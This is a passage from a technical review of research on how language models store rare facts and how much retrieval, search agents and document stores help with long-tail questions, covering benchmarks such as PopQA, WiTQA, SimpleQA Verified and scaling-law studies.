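| Model | WikiProfile: encoded | WikiProfile: known | Li: tier 5 | Li: tier 6 | Li: tier 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 | 67 | 82 | 58 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96 | 66 | 82 | 47 | 21 |
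| GPT-5 | 95 | 62 | 80 | 44 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76 | 37 | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Across all 201 models that Li tested, the median score on tier 7 was about 8%, and the best models reached 22% to 28%. These scores are a poor measure of knowledge, because some very small models do as well as large ones. SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, scored 18%, slightly above GPT-5. Half of the tier's questions are about researchers, and a lucky guess at a research area earns half a point. Tier 6 is a better measure, with SmolLM2 scoring 8% and GPT-5.5 scoring 67%.

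Li's test also counts "I don't know" as a failure, so a cautious model can appear to know less than it does. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the tier 5 questions and scored 51% overall, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of them and scored 73% overall. Caution cannot explain every low score, because GPT-4.1 almost never declined and still missed about half of the tier 6 questions and four-fifths of those in tier 7.

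### Whether the two studies conflict

In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary on Google's research blog, Calderon and Yona (2026) write that the bottleneck has shifted from acquiring knowledge to using it. Li treats accuracy on obscure questions as a measure of how much a model has stored. They explain the same kind of error differently, but the results behind the two explanations are compatible because the studies chose their facts in very different ways.

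Calderon and colleagues wanted to measure even small models, so they chose facts that models had probably encoded. They took these facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, which developers are likely to favor when they choose training text. They discarded a fact if a model with access to Google Search found several possible answers to any of the questions about it. The remaining facts are clearly stated in a prominent place, and other websites have probably copied many of them. Few people may read the article on a minor band, but its first paragraph could still appear in the training text many times.

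A subject's popularity is also only a rough guide to how rare a fact about it is. For the most prominent Wikidata subjects in Li's test, models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. Li attributes the gap to people constantly mentioning a famous bridge without saying when it opened.

Li's top tiers have the opposite bias. Tier 6 contains questions that five of the six reference models got wrong, and tier 7 contains those that all six got wrong. Low scores in these tiers partly result from this selection, just as high encoding rates in WikiProfile partly result from how its facts were selected. Neither study estimates what share of all rare facts a large model has stored.

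The studies also give models very different amounts of help. A typical question in Li's test is a single sentence, such as "In what year was Universitas Imelda Medan founded?" It tests whether a model can produce the fact, so a wrong answer could mean either that the fact is missing from the weights or that the model failed to recall it. The close fit between accuracy and model size doesn't show which, because in the Gemma 3 models both the share of facts encoded and the share of those that the model could recall rose with size, and either increase would raise accuracy on Li's questions.

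The effect of thinking is better evidence that the rarest facts are missing from the weights. Across 30 pairs of models with and without thinking, it raised scores in Li's study by only 2.3 points on average, mostly in the middle tiers, with no gain at tier 7. If models had stored most of the tier 7 facts, thinking should have helped them recall some, as it did in WikiProfile. Tier 6 is less clear. DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 16% of those questions without thinking and 46% with it, which suggests that its weights held many facts it could not recall directly.

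### Whether the context gives the answer away

WikiProfile overstates encoding if a model can guess the answer from the text before it. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this. Their instructions for selecting facts rule out, for example, asking for the country of an airline based in Johannesburg, because a model can answer "South Africa" without knowing anything about the airline. The text about Love and Money does not reveal the name Bobby Paterson. Other items have fewer plausible answers. One asks which institution received the fossil specimen "Apex" on loan in December 2024, and a model might well guess the American Museum of Natural History just by considering large natural history museums.

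The smallest Gemma 3 model encoded only 14% of the facts, so a weak model cannot get most of the answers from the context. A larger model has stored more about museums and musicians and can guess better. Passages about events after a model's training ended would directly test for guessing, since any correct completion would have to be a guess.

Context can also help a model that has stored only part of a fact. Suppose a bare question leaves a hundred plausible names and the article's text narrows them to four. The model needs 6.6 bits of stored information to answer the question but only 2 bits to complete the passage. If it has stored 2 bits, it will pass the encoding test and fail the question. WikiProfile would count the fact as encoded but not recalled, although most of it is missing from the weights. Thinking could help here too, if the model recalled the other band members and used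 them to narrow the choice.

Encoding is therefore probably a matter of degree. The evidence suggests that the largest models have stored something about nearly every fact in WikiProfile, including those from little-read articles, but it doesn't cover facts as obscure as those in Li's top tiers. Giving models the source text for those facts, as WikiProfile does for its own, would show how many are missing from the weights.

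### What a document has to supply

When a fact is missing from the weights, retrieving a page about the subject helps little unless the page states the fact. Letting the model think before it answers doesn't help much either, because it has nothing to recall.

When the weights hold the fact, a less complete document may be enough. WikiProfile's encoding questions resemble a search that returns the right article but cuts it off just before the answer. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for about 79% of the facts, but with the truncated article it passed at least one encoding question for 95%. An ordinary search result would probably help less, because the encoding test requires passing only one question instead of both, and its passage uses the exact wording that the model probably saw in training. Still, the result shows how a document can help a model answer a question without containing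 the answer, and why retrieving text that the model has already trained on can be worthwhile.

This complicates the case for retrieving rare facts instead of storing them, because a model whose weights never held the fact could not use the truncated article this way and would need a better retriever. Calderon and colleagues also argue that stored knowledge matters for fluency, speed and combining facts from different contexts, although WikiProfile does not measure any of these.

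The balance between missing and unrecalled facts also depends on model size. Gemma 3 4B had not encoded 57% of the WikiProfile facts, so a document would usually have to supply the whole answer. Gemini 3 Pro had not encoded about 2%, and thinking without any document was enough to recover most of the facts it failed to recall directly.

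## How much retrieval helps, by how rare the fact is

A retrieved document should help most with facts that a model cannot produce by itself, and many of those are rare. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues and, in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues independently found the largest gains on questions about the rarest facts. Later studies agree, but they also show that rare subjects are harder to search for, which offsets part of the gain.

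### Retraining a model without the relevant documents

Accuracy rises with the number of relevant documents, but something else could cause this, such as the kind of question people ask about famous subjects. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large scrape of the web. They drew 100 trivia questions from each frequency band (1 to 10 relevant documents, 10 to 100, and so on), deleted every document relevant to any of them, about 30% of the text, and trained the model again on what remained.

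The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Accuracy barely changed on questions that had few, because the first model already got most of them wrong. The experiment is good evidence that models know common facts because many documents state them, but it provides less evidence about rare facts.

The researchers then estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts without retrieval. They took questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents from Natural Questions, a standard test set, and plotted the accuracy of BLOOM models of different sizes. Accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size (R² = 0.98). Extending the line to human accuracy gives a model with more than 10¹⁸ parameters, although the paper's introduction puts the figure at 10¹⁵. The larger figure is over five million times the size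 of the biggest BLOOM model, so a small error in the slope would change it greatly. Even the smaller figure is 20 times Smith and colleagues' later estimate for rare research topics, which came from newer models and a different test.

Supplying a document had the same effect with far fewer resources. Kandpal and colleagues gave the GPT-Neo models, an open family with up to 20 billion parameters, the 300 words surrounding the answer in the right Wikipedia article. Accuracy rose sharply and the trend reversed, with the models doing best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, as the human annotators had. They also tried a real search, using BM25 to pick three Wikipedia paragraphs. The models still beat their closed-book scores at every level of frequency, with the biggest gains on rare facts, but BM25 found the answer somewhat less often when the fact was rare.

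### PopQA

Existing test sets had few questions about obscure subjects, so Mallen and colleagues built PopQA. It has about 14,000 questions on 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. They drew the facts at random from Wikidata, so subjects few people read about are well represented.

The ten models tested were four from the GPT-Neo family, four from Meta's OPT family and two versions of GPT-3. The better GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions closed-book, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, the scores were lower and closer together. GPT-3 scored 19%, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo scored 16%, and a GPT-Neo model with 6 billion parameters scored 15%. These scores include some correct guesses. For example, models tended to answer "red" when asked for the color of something, and they could often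 infer a person's country from the name.

Mallen and colleagues concluded that larger models mostly learn more about popular subjects, but Kandpal and colleagues found that size also helped a great deal with rare facts. Much of this difference probably comes from the questions they used, because a trivia question with 50 relevant documents is much less obscure than a typical question about PopQA's least popular subjects.

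When Mallen and colleagues gave GPT-3 one paragraph from Contriever, a retriever that uses learned embeddings, its overall accuracy rose by 7 percentage points. With Contriever's paragraphs, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters beat GPT-3 without retrieval on the 4,000 least popular questions. On the most popular subjects, retrieval made little difference or lowered accuracy.

The gain of 7 points is the difference between two larger numbers. Retrieval corrected 17% of GPT-3's answers and spoiled 10%:

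| GPT-3 closed-book | GPT-3 with a paragraph | Share of questions | Paragraph contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 24% | 83% |
| wrong | right | 17% | 88% |
| right | wrong | 10% | 14% |
| wrong | wrong | 49% | 11% |

From these figures, we can calculate GPT-3's accuracy separately for questions where Contriever's paragraph contained the answer and questions where it didn't. The paragraph contained the answer for 42% of the questions, and on those, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 51% closed-book to 84% with retrieval. On the other 58%, retrieval lowered its accuracy from 22% to 10%, for reasons covered in the later discussion of knowledge conflicts.

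### Retrieving only below a popularity threshold

Let h be the retriever's hit rate, meaning the share of questions for which it fetches a passage with the answer. Let a be the model's accuracy when it has such a passage, and b its accuracy when the passage lacks the answer. Then

accuracy with retrieval = h × a + (1 − h) × b

For GPT-3 on PopQA, accuracy with retrieval works out to 0.42 × 0.84 + 0.58 × 0.10, or about 41%. Retrieval is worth using on a group of questions if it exceeds the model's closed-book accuracy on the same group. Closed-book accuracy drops steeply as subjects become obscure. If the hit rate drops less steeply, retrieval helps below some level of popularity and hurts above it.

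Mallen and colleagues turned this into a rule they call adaptive retrieval. The system looks up the page views of the question's subject and retrieves only if they are below a threshold. For each relation, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of questions. In the best version, GPT-3 used Contriever's paragraph below the threshold. Above it, GPT-3 wrote a background paragraph from its own weights before answering. This scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best method that treated all questions alike. Always picking the better of GPT-3's closed-book answer and its answer based on Contriever's paragraph would have scored 51%, the sum of the first three rows of the table.

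The rule also saves money and time, because skipping retrieval keeps the input shorter. Compared with retrieving for every question, it halved the cost of using GPT-3 and cut response times for the open models by up to 9%. The savings depend on how many questions the model can answer without retrieval. With BM25 as the retriever, GPT-3 needed retrieval for only 40% of the questions, while the smallest models used it for almost all of them. The savings also depend on how many questions are about popular subjects. On EntityQuestions, an older dataset with few such questions, the rule cut GPT-3's costs by only 15%.

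Page views are hard to use in a working system because it would first have to identify the subject of each question, and subjects without an article have no page views. In *On the Role of Long-tail Knowledge in Retrieval Augmented Large Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2024) instead used word statistics and meaning to score how rare a question's content is, and retrieved only when the score was high. On average, their system answered more than four times as fast as systems that always retrieved, and was more accurate.

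### Rare subjects and rare relations

In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) built a test set, WiTQA, to separate a subject's popularity from the rarity of a fact about it. They extracted facts from the opening sections of Wikipedia articles and counted how often each subject appeared and how often it appeared with a given relation. WiTQA has 14,837 questions on 32 relations, covering subject-relation pairs that occur anywhere from once to more than a thousand times. About 65% of the questions in PopQA concern pairs that never appeared in these opening sections.

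The pair's count predicted closed-book accuracy better than page views did. Accuracy rose steadily with the pair's count in all ten models, from a 60-million-parameter Flan-T5 to GPT-4, but it did not rise steadily with page views.

Maekawa and colleagues then split the questions at the median of each count, which was 12 for subjects and 5 for pairs:

- When both counts were high, the GPT models answered more than 80% of the questions closed-book, and only small models needed retrieval.
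- When both were low, even the GPT models did badly, and retrieval helped every model.
- For an obscure subject with a common relation, large models did about as well as BM25 or better. In this group, at least half of what Wikipedia's openings state about the subject concerns the one relation, so a model that has learned anything about the subject has probably learned this.
- For a well-known subject with a rare relation, large models again matched or beat BM25, partly because BM25 did so badly. Its top passage contained the answer less than 60% of the time.

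The last group is a problem for the idea of leaving rare facts to documents. Thousands of passages mention a famous person, and the retriever has to find the few that state the fact needed. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered from its weights that George H. W. Bush studied at Yale. BM25 then retrieved a passage about Bush's presidential library, which is on the Texas A&M University campus, and GPT-3.5 changed its answer to Texas A&M. The search worked for the novelist Ellen Litman, who is far less famous. GPT-3.5 had answered Stanford, and the top passage was a short biography that named the University of Pittsburgh.

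The finding that retrieval harms answers about popular facts has two qualifications. First, when given a poor passage, the GPT models often responded that it did not contain the information. The test counts this as an error, but it is less harmful than a false answer. Second, the harm depends on the retriever. In all four groups, GTR and BGE, two embedding retrievers trained on questions about Wikipedia, found the answer more often than the models could recall it. That advantage may not carry over to other document stores, for which a retriever has had no such training.

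Maekawa and colleagues also tried using both counts to decide whether to retrieve or rely on the weights, which raised accuracy by up to 10.1%.

### Recent models with and without web search

These studies used old models and an old setup, in which a model gets one paragraph from a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Current systems can search the whole web, read several pages and search again.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, offer the clearest comparison. Their test has 1,000 short questions, mostly about obscure details, such as how many games Matija Radović played for Hofstra University's basketball team in the 2017–18 season (25). The score, called F1, combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, C, with the share it gets right among those it attempts, P:

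F1 = 2 × C × P / (C + P)

A model that attempts every question has an F1 equal to its accuracy. One that attempts half the questions and gets 80% of those right has an F1 of 53%, although it has answered only 40% of the test correctly. In September 2025, the best closed-book score was 55.6%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas models with search tools get almost every question right.

This is a far larger gain than in PopQA, but the way the questions were made favors search. SimpleQA Verified is a filtered version of an OpenAI test in which two people had each found a web page that supported the answer. Haas and colleagues dropped questions on which sources disagreed irreconcilably, as well as questions that all the leading models could already answer closed-book. The remaining facts are hard to remember and known to be on the web. The near-perfect score therefore shows how well search works when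 a clear answer exists online, but not how often rare facts have such an answer.

Haas and colleagues also removed 809 of 2,664 questions (30%) because the supporting pages belonged to publishers that restrict how AI companies use their sites. Google, for example, lets publishers keep their pages out of both the training data for Gemini models and the material those models retrieve. Haas and colleagues note that very few websites may hold the answer to a niche question. If all of those sites opt out, a model can neither learn the fact nor look it up.

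The most useful figures by popularity come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RPDR*, although they used older models. They divided the PopQA questions by the frequency of their subjects into long-tail (10 to 100), infrequent (100 to 10,000) and frequent (above 10,000). The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy and the hit rate of each retriever, including the researchers' own, RPDR. The hit rate here is the percentage of questions for which at least one of the retriever's top ten passages contained the answer.

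| Retriever | Hit rate: long-tail | Hit rate: infrequent | Hit rate: frequent | Accuracy: long-tail | Accuracy: infrequent | Accuracy: frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 22.7 | 36.4 | 50.3 |
| BM25 | 62.6 | 46.2 | 53.8 | 30.5 | 31.8 | 42.6 |
| Contriever | 52.3 | 53.3 | 80.0 | 29.7 | 41.5 | 52.7 |
| RPDR | 74.5 | 76.8 | 81.3 | 41.4 | 42.9 | 52.1 |

With RPDR, retrieval added 19 points on long-tail questions, 6.5 on infrequent ones and 2 on frequent ones, the same pattern as in 2022. But GPT-3.5 without retrieval was still more accurate on frequent subjects than it was on long-tail subjects with the best retriever, so retrieval narrowed the gap between common and rare facts but did not close it.

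### Whether search agents search when they need to

A search agent is a model that decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. To measure how much such agents can answer without searching, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) switched off their search tools on four tests, including BrowseComp, whose questions are meant to require long searches. DeepSeek-V4-Pro still answered 20.4% of the BrowseComp questions from its weights, and search added 49.4 points. MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score without search but gained only 28.5 points from it. Some of that difference is unavoidable, since a model that knows more answers has fewer left to find. An agent that starts with the right answer in mind also has an easier task, because it can search for confirmation.

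*REDSearcher* (2026) describes an agent that scored lowest of the systems compared when it had no tools, but did well once it could search. The other systems may have learned more in training, or their training text may have contained some of the test questions. In either case, the gain from turning on the tools measures search ability better than the final score does.

More searching does not necessarily produce better answers. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) gave every model the same search engine, so that differences in score would come from how the models used it. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score and searched less on average than the other top models, while xAI's Grok models searched the most. But average counts don't show whether a model searched on the right questions. A model might search less because it correctly recognizes what it knows, writes better queries, or stops too early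 and happens to be right. Telling these apart would require comparing each decision to search with the model's closed-book answer to the same question, as Mallen and colleagues did for GPT-3.

### Why retrievers miss rare names

An embedding retriever is itself a neural network trained on text, so it can be weak on rare subjects, just like the language model it is meant to help. Sciavolino and colleagues built EntityQuestions in 2021 to test this with simple questions about named subjects, drawn from Wikidata. Zhang and colleagues recount that embedding retrievers did worse on rare subjects than older word-matching methods.

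Embedding models are still largely worse at finding answers about rare subjects. Contriever's hit rate on PopQA was 80% for frequent subjects and 52% for long-tail ones. NV-Embed, a much larger and newer embedding model, reached 90% on frequent subjects but only 55% on long-tail ones, so most of its improvement was on subjects that were already easy to find. BM25 did not favor frequent subjects, and it found 63% of the long-tail answers. On the long-tail part of EntityQuestions, BM25 and the newer embedding models were about equal.

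BM25 gives a rare name extra weight, whereas an embedding may capture little about a name that was rare in the network's training data. When the question was where Pope John XIX was born, Contriever returned a page about John X of Antioch, a living patriarch born in Syria. It matched the common word "John" but not the numeral.

Zhang and colleagues trained the retriever Contriever further on questions about rare subjects. They used templates to write tens of thousands of questions about rare Wikidata subjects and converted each one into an embedding. They kept only the questions that a second network could reconstruct from the embedding alone, which showed that the embedding had preserved the subject's name. The resulting retriever, RPDR, raised the long-tail hit rate on PopQA from 52% to 75%, compared with 67% for the same amount of training on randomly chosen questions. It probably helped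 that the training questions came from the same kind of source and template as PopQA's. On EntityQuestions, the improvement over Contriever was smaller, at 12 points.

RPDR cannot help with names that the embedding doesn't preserve, because they fail the reconstruction test and are left out of its training data. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 of RPDR's failures and found that 72% involved names with unusual spellings or characters, such as Ernő Noskó, a Hungarian footballer. BM25 handles such names better. Using a small classifier to send each question to either BM25 or RPDR raised the long-tail hit rate to 79%.

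Another 24% of the failures came from ambiguous questions. In "Who is the creator of Finale?", Finale could be a song or an album, but the test accepts only one answer. Xion, Hadler and colleagues (2026) found in *LongTailQA* that 8% to 30% of the long-tail questions in PopQA, WiTQA and EntityQuestions were about subjects that share their names with others. Adding a detail to identify the subject raised accuracy by up to 24.7%. Systems with retrieval benefited much more than closed-book models, perhaps because the detail led the search to the right page. The older tests therefore understate how well retrieval works on rare subjects when the question is clear. But people also ask ambiguous questions outside of tests, and a search is more likely to miss the less famous of two subjects with the same name.

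Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) found in *With Argus Eyes* that embedding retrievers consistently miss certain subjects, which the paper calls blind spots. They took a large random sample of Wikidata subjects with Wikipedia articles and searched for each one using the opening paragraph of a related article. For instance, a search with the paragraph on Romanesque architecture should bring up a Romanesque church. One retriever, Contriever, ranked the right subject in the top 50 of 800 candidates about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for random picks. This search is harder than one for an ordinary factual question, which usually names its subject.

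A simple program could predict from a subject's embedding how often the retriever would find it, and its predictions correlated with the measured rates at 0.64 to 0.78. Taghavi and colleagues used such predictions to flag the subjects most likely to be missed before anyone had searched for them. They then added background from Wikipedia to the documents that mentioned those subjects, which improved ranking quality by 3 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. They did not sort subjects by popularity, so their results do not establish that rare ones are missed more often. Adding background also requires a reference text about the subject, which the most obscure subjects lack.

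### Rare words in kNN-LM

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested whether kNN-LM helps most with rare patterns by sorting the words to be predicted by how common they were. It used GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a store of about 117 million tokens from Wikipedia.

The system mixes the model's own prediction with one from the most similar stored contexts, called neighbors:

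p = 0.25 × p(neighbors) + 0.75 × p(model)

The mixture improves on the model only if the neighbors give the right token a higher probability than the model does. For tokens that appeared more than about 100,000 times in the store, the neighbors generally gave at least as high a probability as the model. For rarer tokens, they gave a lower one, because the right token was usually missing from the 1,024 retrieved neighbors. When it is missing, p(neighbors) is zero and the mixture gives the token three-quarters of the model's probability, which adds about 0.4 bits to the log loss. The system still lowered the average loss because of its gains on common tokens.

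A rare token is different from a rare fact. The year in "founded in 1911" is a common token, while "recommendation" counted as rare in this experiment. The results therefore do not show that kNN-LM fails on rare facts, but they make the case that it is especially good at them much weaker. The cause is also similar to that of the trouble with names. Stored contexts for rare tokens lie far apart and are mixed in with contexts for other tokens, so a search for the nearest contexts tends to return the wrong word.

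### When the model has the right passage

A wrong answer can come from the retriever failing to fetch the right passage, or from the reader, the language model, failing to use it. On PopQA, GPT-3 with Contriever got 59% of the questions wrong. In 52 of every 59 errors, the retrieved paragraph did not contain the answer, so most of the errors began with the retriever.

The WiTQA results are similar. When Maekawa and colleagues gave models a passage known to support the answer, every model improved, and even the Flan-T5 model with 60 million parameters reached 78% accuracy. With ordinary retrievers, in 82% to 89% of cases GPT-3.5 either had a passage containing the answer and got it right, or had a passage without the answer and got it wrong. Small models made most of the remaining reading errors. For example, one passage described Susanna Wesley as the daughter of Samuel Annesley and Mary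 White, and the mother of John and Charles Wesley. When asked who Charles Wesley's mother was, the smallest model answered "Mary White", apparently because small models tend to pick a name that appears near the question's words in the passage.

Retrieval helps less with questions that require more than copying a name. In *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions. They combined four retrievers with four document stores, including one of 16 million abstracts from PubMed (the main index of medical research) and one from the website Yahoo Answers. Retrieval usually changed scores by only one or two points, and on multiple-choice exams it often lowered them. Mistral-7B, for example, fell from 75.7% to between 68.6% and 72.3%, depending on the document store.

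This is consistent with the results on rare facts. Most of the models answered more than 80% of the exam questions correctly without retrieval, so they had little to gain, and exams test knowledge that textbooks repeat. Nourbakhsh and colleagues did not sort the questions by rarity, but they suggest that retrieval may help more with specialized factual questions. The one large gain fits that suggestion. It came on questions that experts had based on PubMed papers, where searching PubMed raised the score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 from 21.9 to 29.0. The score measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer, so it is only a rough guide to whether the answer is correct.

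To test how well models use retrieved passages, separately from how well retrievers find them, Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose 100 yes/no/maybe questions for which another language model judged that every retriever had found enough information. With BM25's passages, the large Llama model went from 41% to 66%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about the same size, went from 38% to 35%, a drop well within the margin of error for 100 questions. The two models therefore differed by about 30 points in how well they used the same evidence. Deciding whether a study supports a conclusion takes more judgment than finding a birthplace, which may be why reading errors matter more here than in PopQA.

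The researchers then mixed 20 unrelated documents with the relevant ones. The large Llama model's accuracy fell from 66% to 26%, below the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers. All five models did worse than they had with no documents. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle unrelated documents better.

Clutter matters especially for rare facts, because fetching more passages is an obvious way to make up for a weak retriever. A longer list raises the hit rate h in the earlier formula but can lower a, the accuracy when the answer is present. Contriever's long-tail hit rate on PopQA rose from 52% to 59% when Zhang and colleagues counted the top 20 passages instead of the top ten. But Xion and colleagues found that simply retrieving more passages did not improve answers to long-tail questions, even though systems with retrieval were highly accurate when given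 only the right information.

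## How far looking up can replace remembering

Retrieval can raise a model's accuracy without replacing anything in its weights. Testing whether it is a substitute requires holding accuracy fixed and measuring how much retrieval reduces the need for parameters, training text or stored facts. Shao, He and colleagues (2024) compared Pythia models this way in *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*. With a document store of 100 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model matched the 12-billion-parameter model on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. With a larger store, the smaller model did better than the larger one.

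To test whether retrieval is a complement, compare how much it adds to models that store different amounts. The earlier formula for accuracy with retrieval gives

gain = h × a + (1 − h) × b − c

where h is again the hit rate, a and b are accuracy with and without the answer in the passage, and c is closed-book accuracy. A larger model has a higher c, which leaves less for retrieval to add, but it may also read better, which raises a. Whether the gain shrinks or grows with model size depends on which effect is stronger.

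Retrieval can pass both tests. A store might save a small model 11 billion parameters and still help a large model more than the small one. Retrieval can make stored facts unnecessary only if h is near 1 and a is high even in a model that stores almost none of the facts.

### The case for a model of fixed size

Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, argue that looking facts up can fully replace storing them in a model's weights. They support this with two theorems, one about models that answer from their weights and one about models that can query a database. In both, the model has to give the right value for every combination of a person's name and an attribute, such as birthplace.

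The theorem about weights follows from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(bP) possible settings. Every possible database needs its own setting, because a fixed set of weights always gives the same answers. If the database covers n people and has attributes with k₁, k₂ and so on possible values, there are (k₁ × k₂ × …)ⁿ possible databases. Taking logarithms gives

P ≥ (n / b) × (log₂ k₁ + log₂ k₂ + …)

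so the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of people. In the experiments that accompany the theorems, each invented person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100), which makes 31.2 bits. The theorem then requires at least two 16-bit parameters per person. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it would take about 16.

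For the model with a database, Houliston and colleagues construct a network of at most eight layers that answers every question correctly, however many people there are. It identifies the attribute from the wording of the question and writes the fixed opening of a query, such as "FIND birthplace FOR". It then copies the name from the question one token at a time, and copies the value that the database returns. Copying works for names the model has never seen, so the network doesn't need to be larger to handle a million new people. The bound on its size does grow with the square of the number of attributes, because the construction reserves space in the network for each one.

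The assumptions are strong. The database holds exactly one value for each name and attribute and returns it whenever the query is well formed, so the hit rate is 1 by definition. All questions about an attribute use the same wording, and no two people share a name, so the misspelled names and namesakes that made retrievers fail on PopQA cannot occur. The theorem about weights also treats every combination of values as possible, so no fact helps predict another. Both theorems concern which weights exist, and training might not find them.

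### When small models stop memorizing

Houliston and colleagues then trained networks with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters and looked for the smallest that could answer 95% of the questions about a given database. Without a lookup tool, the models needed about eight more parameters for each additional fact. The facts averaged 7.8 bits each, so the models stored just under 1 bit per parameter, close to what Allen-Zhu and Li found with 100 exposures per fact.

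Models with the tool also memorized facts when the database was small. Up to about 1,000 facts, they needed more parameters as the database grew, and they did worse on a new database than a program that always gives the same answer. Beyond 1,000 facts, the required size leveled off and the models could query databases about people they had never seen. A plausible explanation is that 1,000 facts cover only 250 people, few enough to memorize one by one, whereas learning a general rule for copying names becomes worthwhile when there are more.

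A lookup tool therefore stops a model from memorizing only if the training data also contains more facts than the model can easily store. The threshold of 1,000 is specific to this setup, and a model with much more spare capacity could keep memorizing beyond it.

In another experiment, the researchers made facts depend on each other. They varied the probability that a person's birthplace, address and occupation were determined by family name rather than chosen at random. The stronger the dependence, the fewer parameters the models needed to store the same number of facts. Lookup therefore saves the most parameters on facts that can't be inferred from others, such as birth dates.

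The researchers also taught up to 50,000 of these facts to models that had already finished their main training, ranging from SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. When the set of facts was large enough, the models learned to query the database in fewer than 20 training steps, and their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a passage, hardly changed. Memorizing the facts instead took many more steps and lowered the HellaSwag scores, especially in small models.

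Houliston and colleagues attribute this damage to limited capacity and to interference between old and new knowledge. Capacity can hardly be the main cause, because all 50,000 facts come to about 390,000 bits, and at 2 bits per parameter even the smallest model can hold about 270 million bits. Long training on one narrow kind of text is a likelier cause, and mixing in ordinary text might reduce the harm. The experiment is good evidence for using a database to add facts to a finished model, but weaker evidence about facts that a model learns during its main training.

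### Trading training text for a document store

Singh and colleagues measured the trade-off on web text rather than a clean database. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens, using the design of OLMo-2, an open family of language models. Each model could search a store of up to 20 billion tokens. In the main experiments, the store contained text that the model had not trained on.

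On nine tests, they measured the perplexity of the correct answer, which is the log loss converted back from logarithms. A perplexity of 1 would mean the model was certain of the correct answer, and higher values are worse. They then fitted this law:

L = A × N^−α + B × D^−β + L₀ − C × N^−δ × (D/10N)^−ζ × log(1 + ηR)

L is the perplexity, and N, D and R are the numbers of parameters, training tokens and tokens in the store, in billions. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. The first two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow, and L₀ is the perplexity that remains however large both become.

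The last term, the gain from retrieval, contains a logarithm, so once the store is large, each doubling adds about the same amount and the gain per token keeps falling. Retrieval helps more in small models if δ is positive, and more in models with little training per parameter if ζ is positive.

Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine tests. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of mostly obscure facts, δ was 0.81. A model a tenth the size therefore gained about 6.5 times as much (10^0.81) from the same store, given the same amount of training per parameter. On Natural Questions, the factor was 4. The law predicted results left out of the fitting with an average error of about 6%.

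The same fit shows how many training tokens each token in the store replaces. For a model trained on D tokens with a store of R tokens, the first three terms give the number of training tokens, D′, that the model would need to reach the same perplexity without the store. Each token in the store therefore replaces (D′ − D)/R training tokens. On Natural Questions, this figure was 0.2 when the model had seen one training token per parameter, 2.7 at ten, and 13.6 at a hundred. Across all the tests, the break-even point was about five training tokens per parameter.

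The rate rises partly because further training improves a well-trained model so little that even a small gain from retrieval matches the gain from a great deal of training text. The rates also range from below zero to almost 2,000 across tests, so the upward trend is more reliable than any particular figure.

### How large the library has to be

In the median case, a store with one token per model parameter (a billion tokens for a model with a billion parameters) gave 91% of the largest gain. Stores up to 20 times that size added little. Even so, the smaller store is probably not enough for rare facts.

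Singh and colleagues filled the stores with randomly chosen pieces of web text. If only three pages in a trillion tokens state a fact, a random sample of a billion tokens has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them, and a sample of 20 billion has about a 6% chance. So most of the early gain must come from something other than finding rare facts.

The passages the researchers inspected support this. For factual questions, they were often on topic but did not consistently contain the answer. For a question about legal history, for instance, retrieval returned medieval court records. Such a passage can make medieval names and dates more probable, including the right one, without stating the fact. The share of exactly correct answers on SimpleQA and Natural Questions hardly varied. Retrieval did sometimes supply the fact itself. When asked what year the first Australian prime minister was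 elected, a model answered 1977 without retrieval and 1901 with it.

A larger library helps with rare facts mainly by containing more of them, and the 91% figure does not measure how many it contains. A library chosen for its coverage of a subject could be far smaller than a random sample that covers the subject equally well.

Singh and colleagues also built stores from text that the models had already trained on. For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving from these stores provided 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving new text. The difference was largest in lightly trained models and generally approached zero with more training. The researchers conclude that retrieval mostly gives a model access to information it has already seen.

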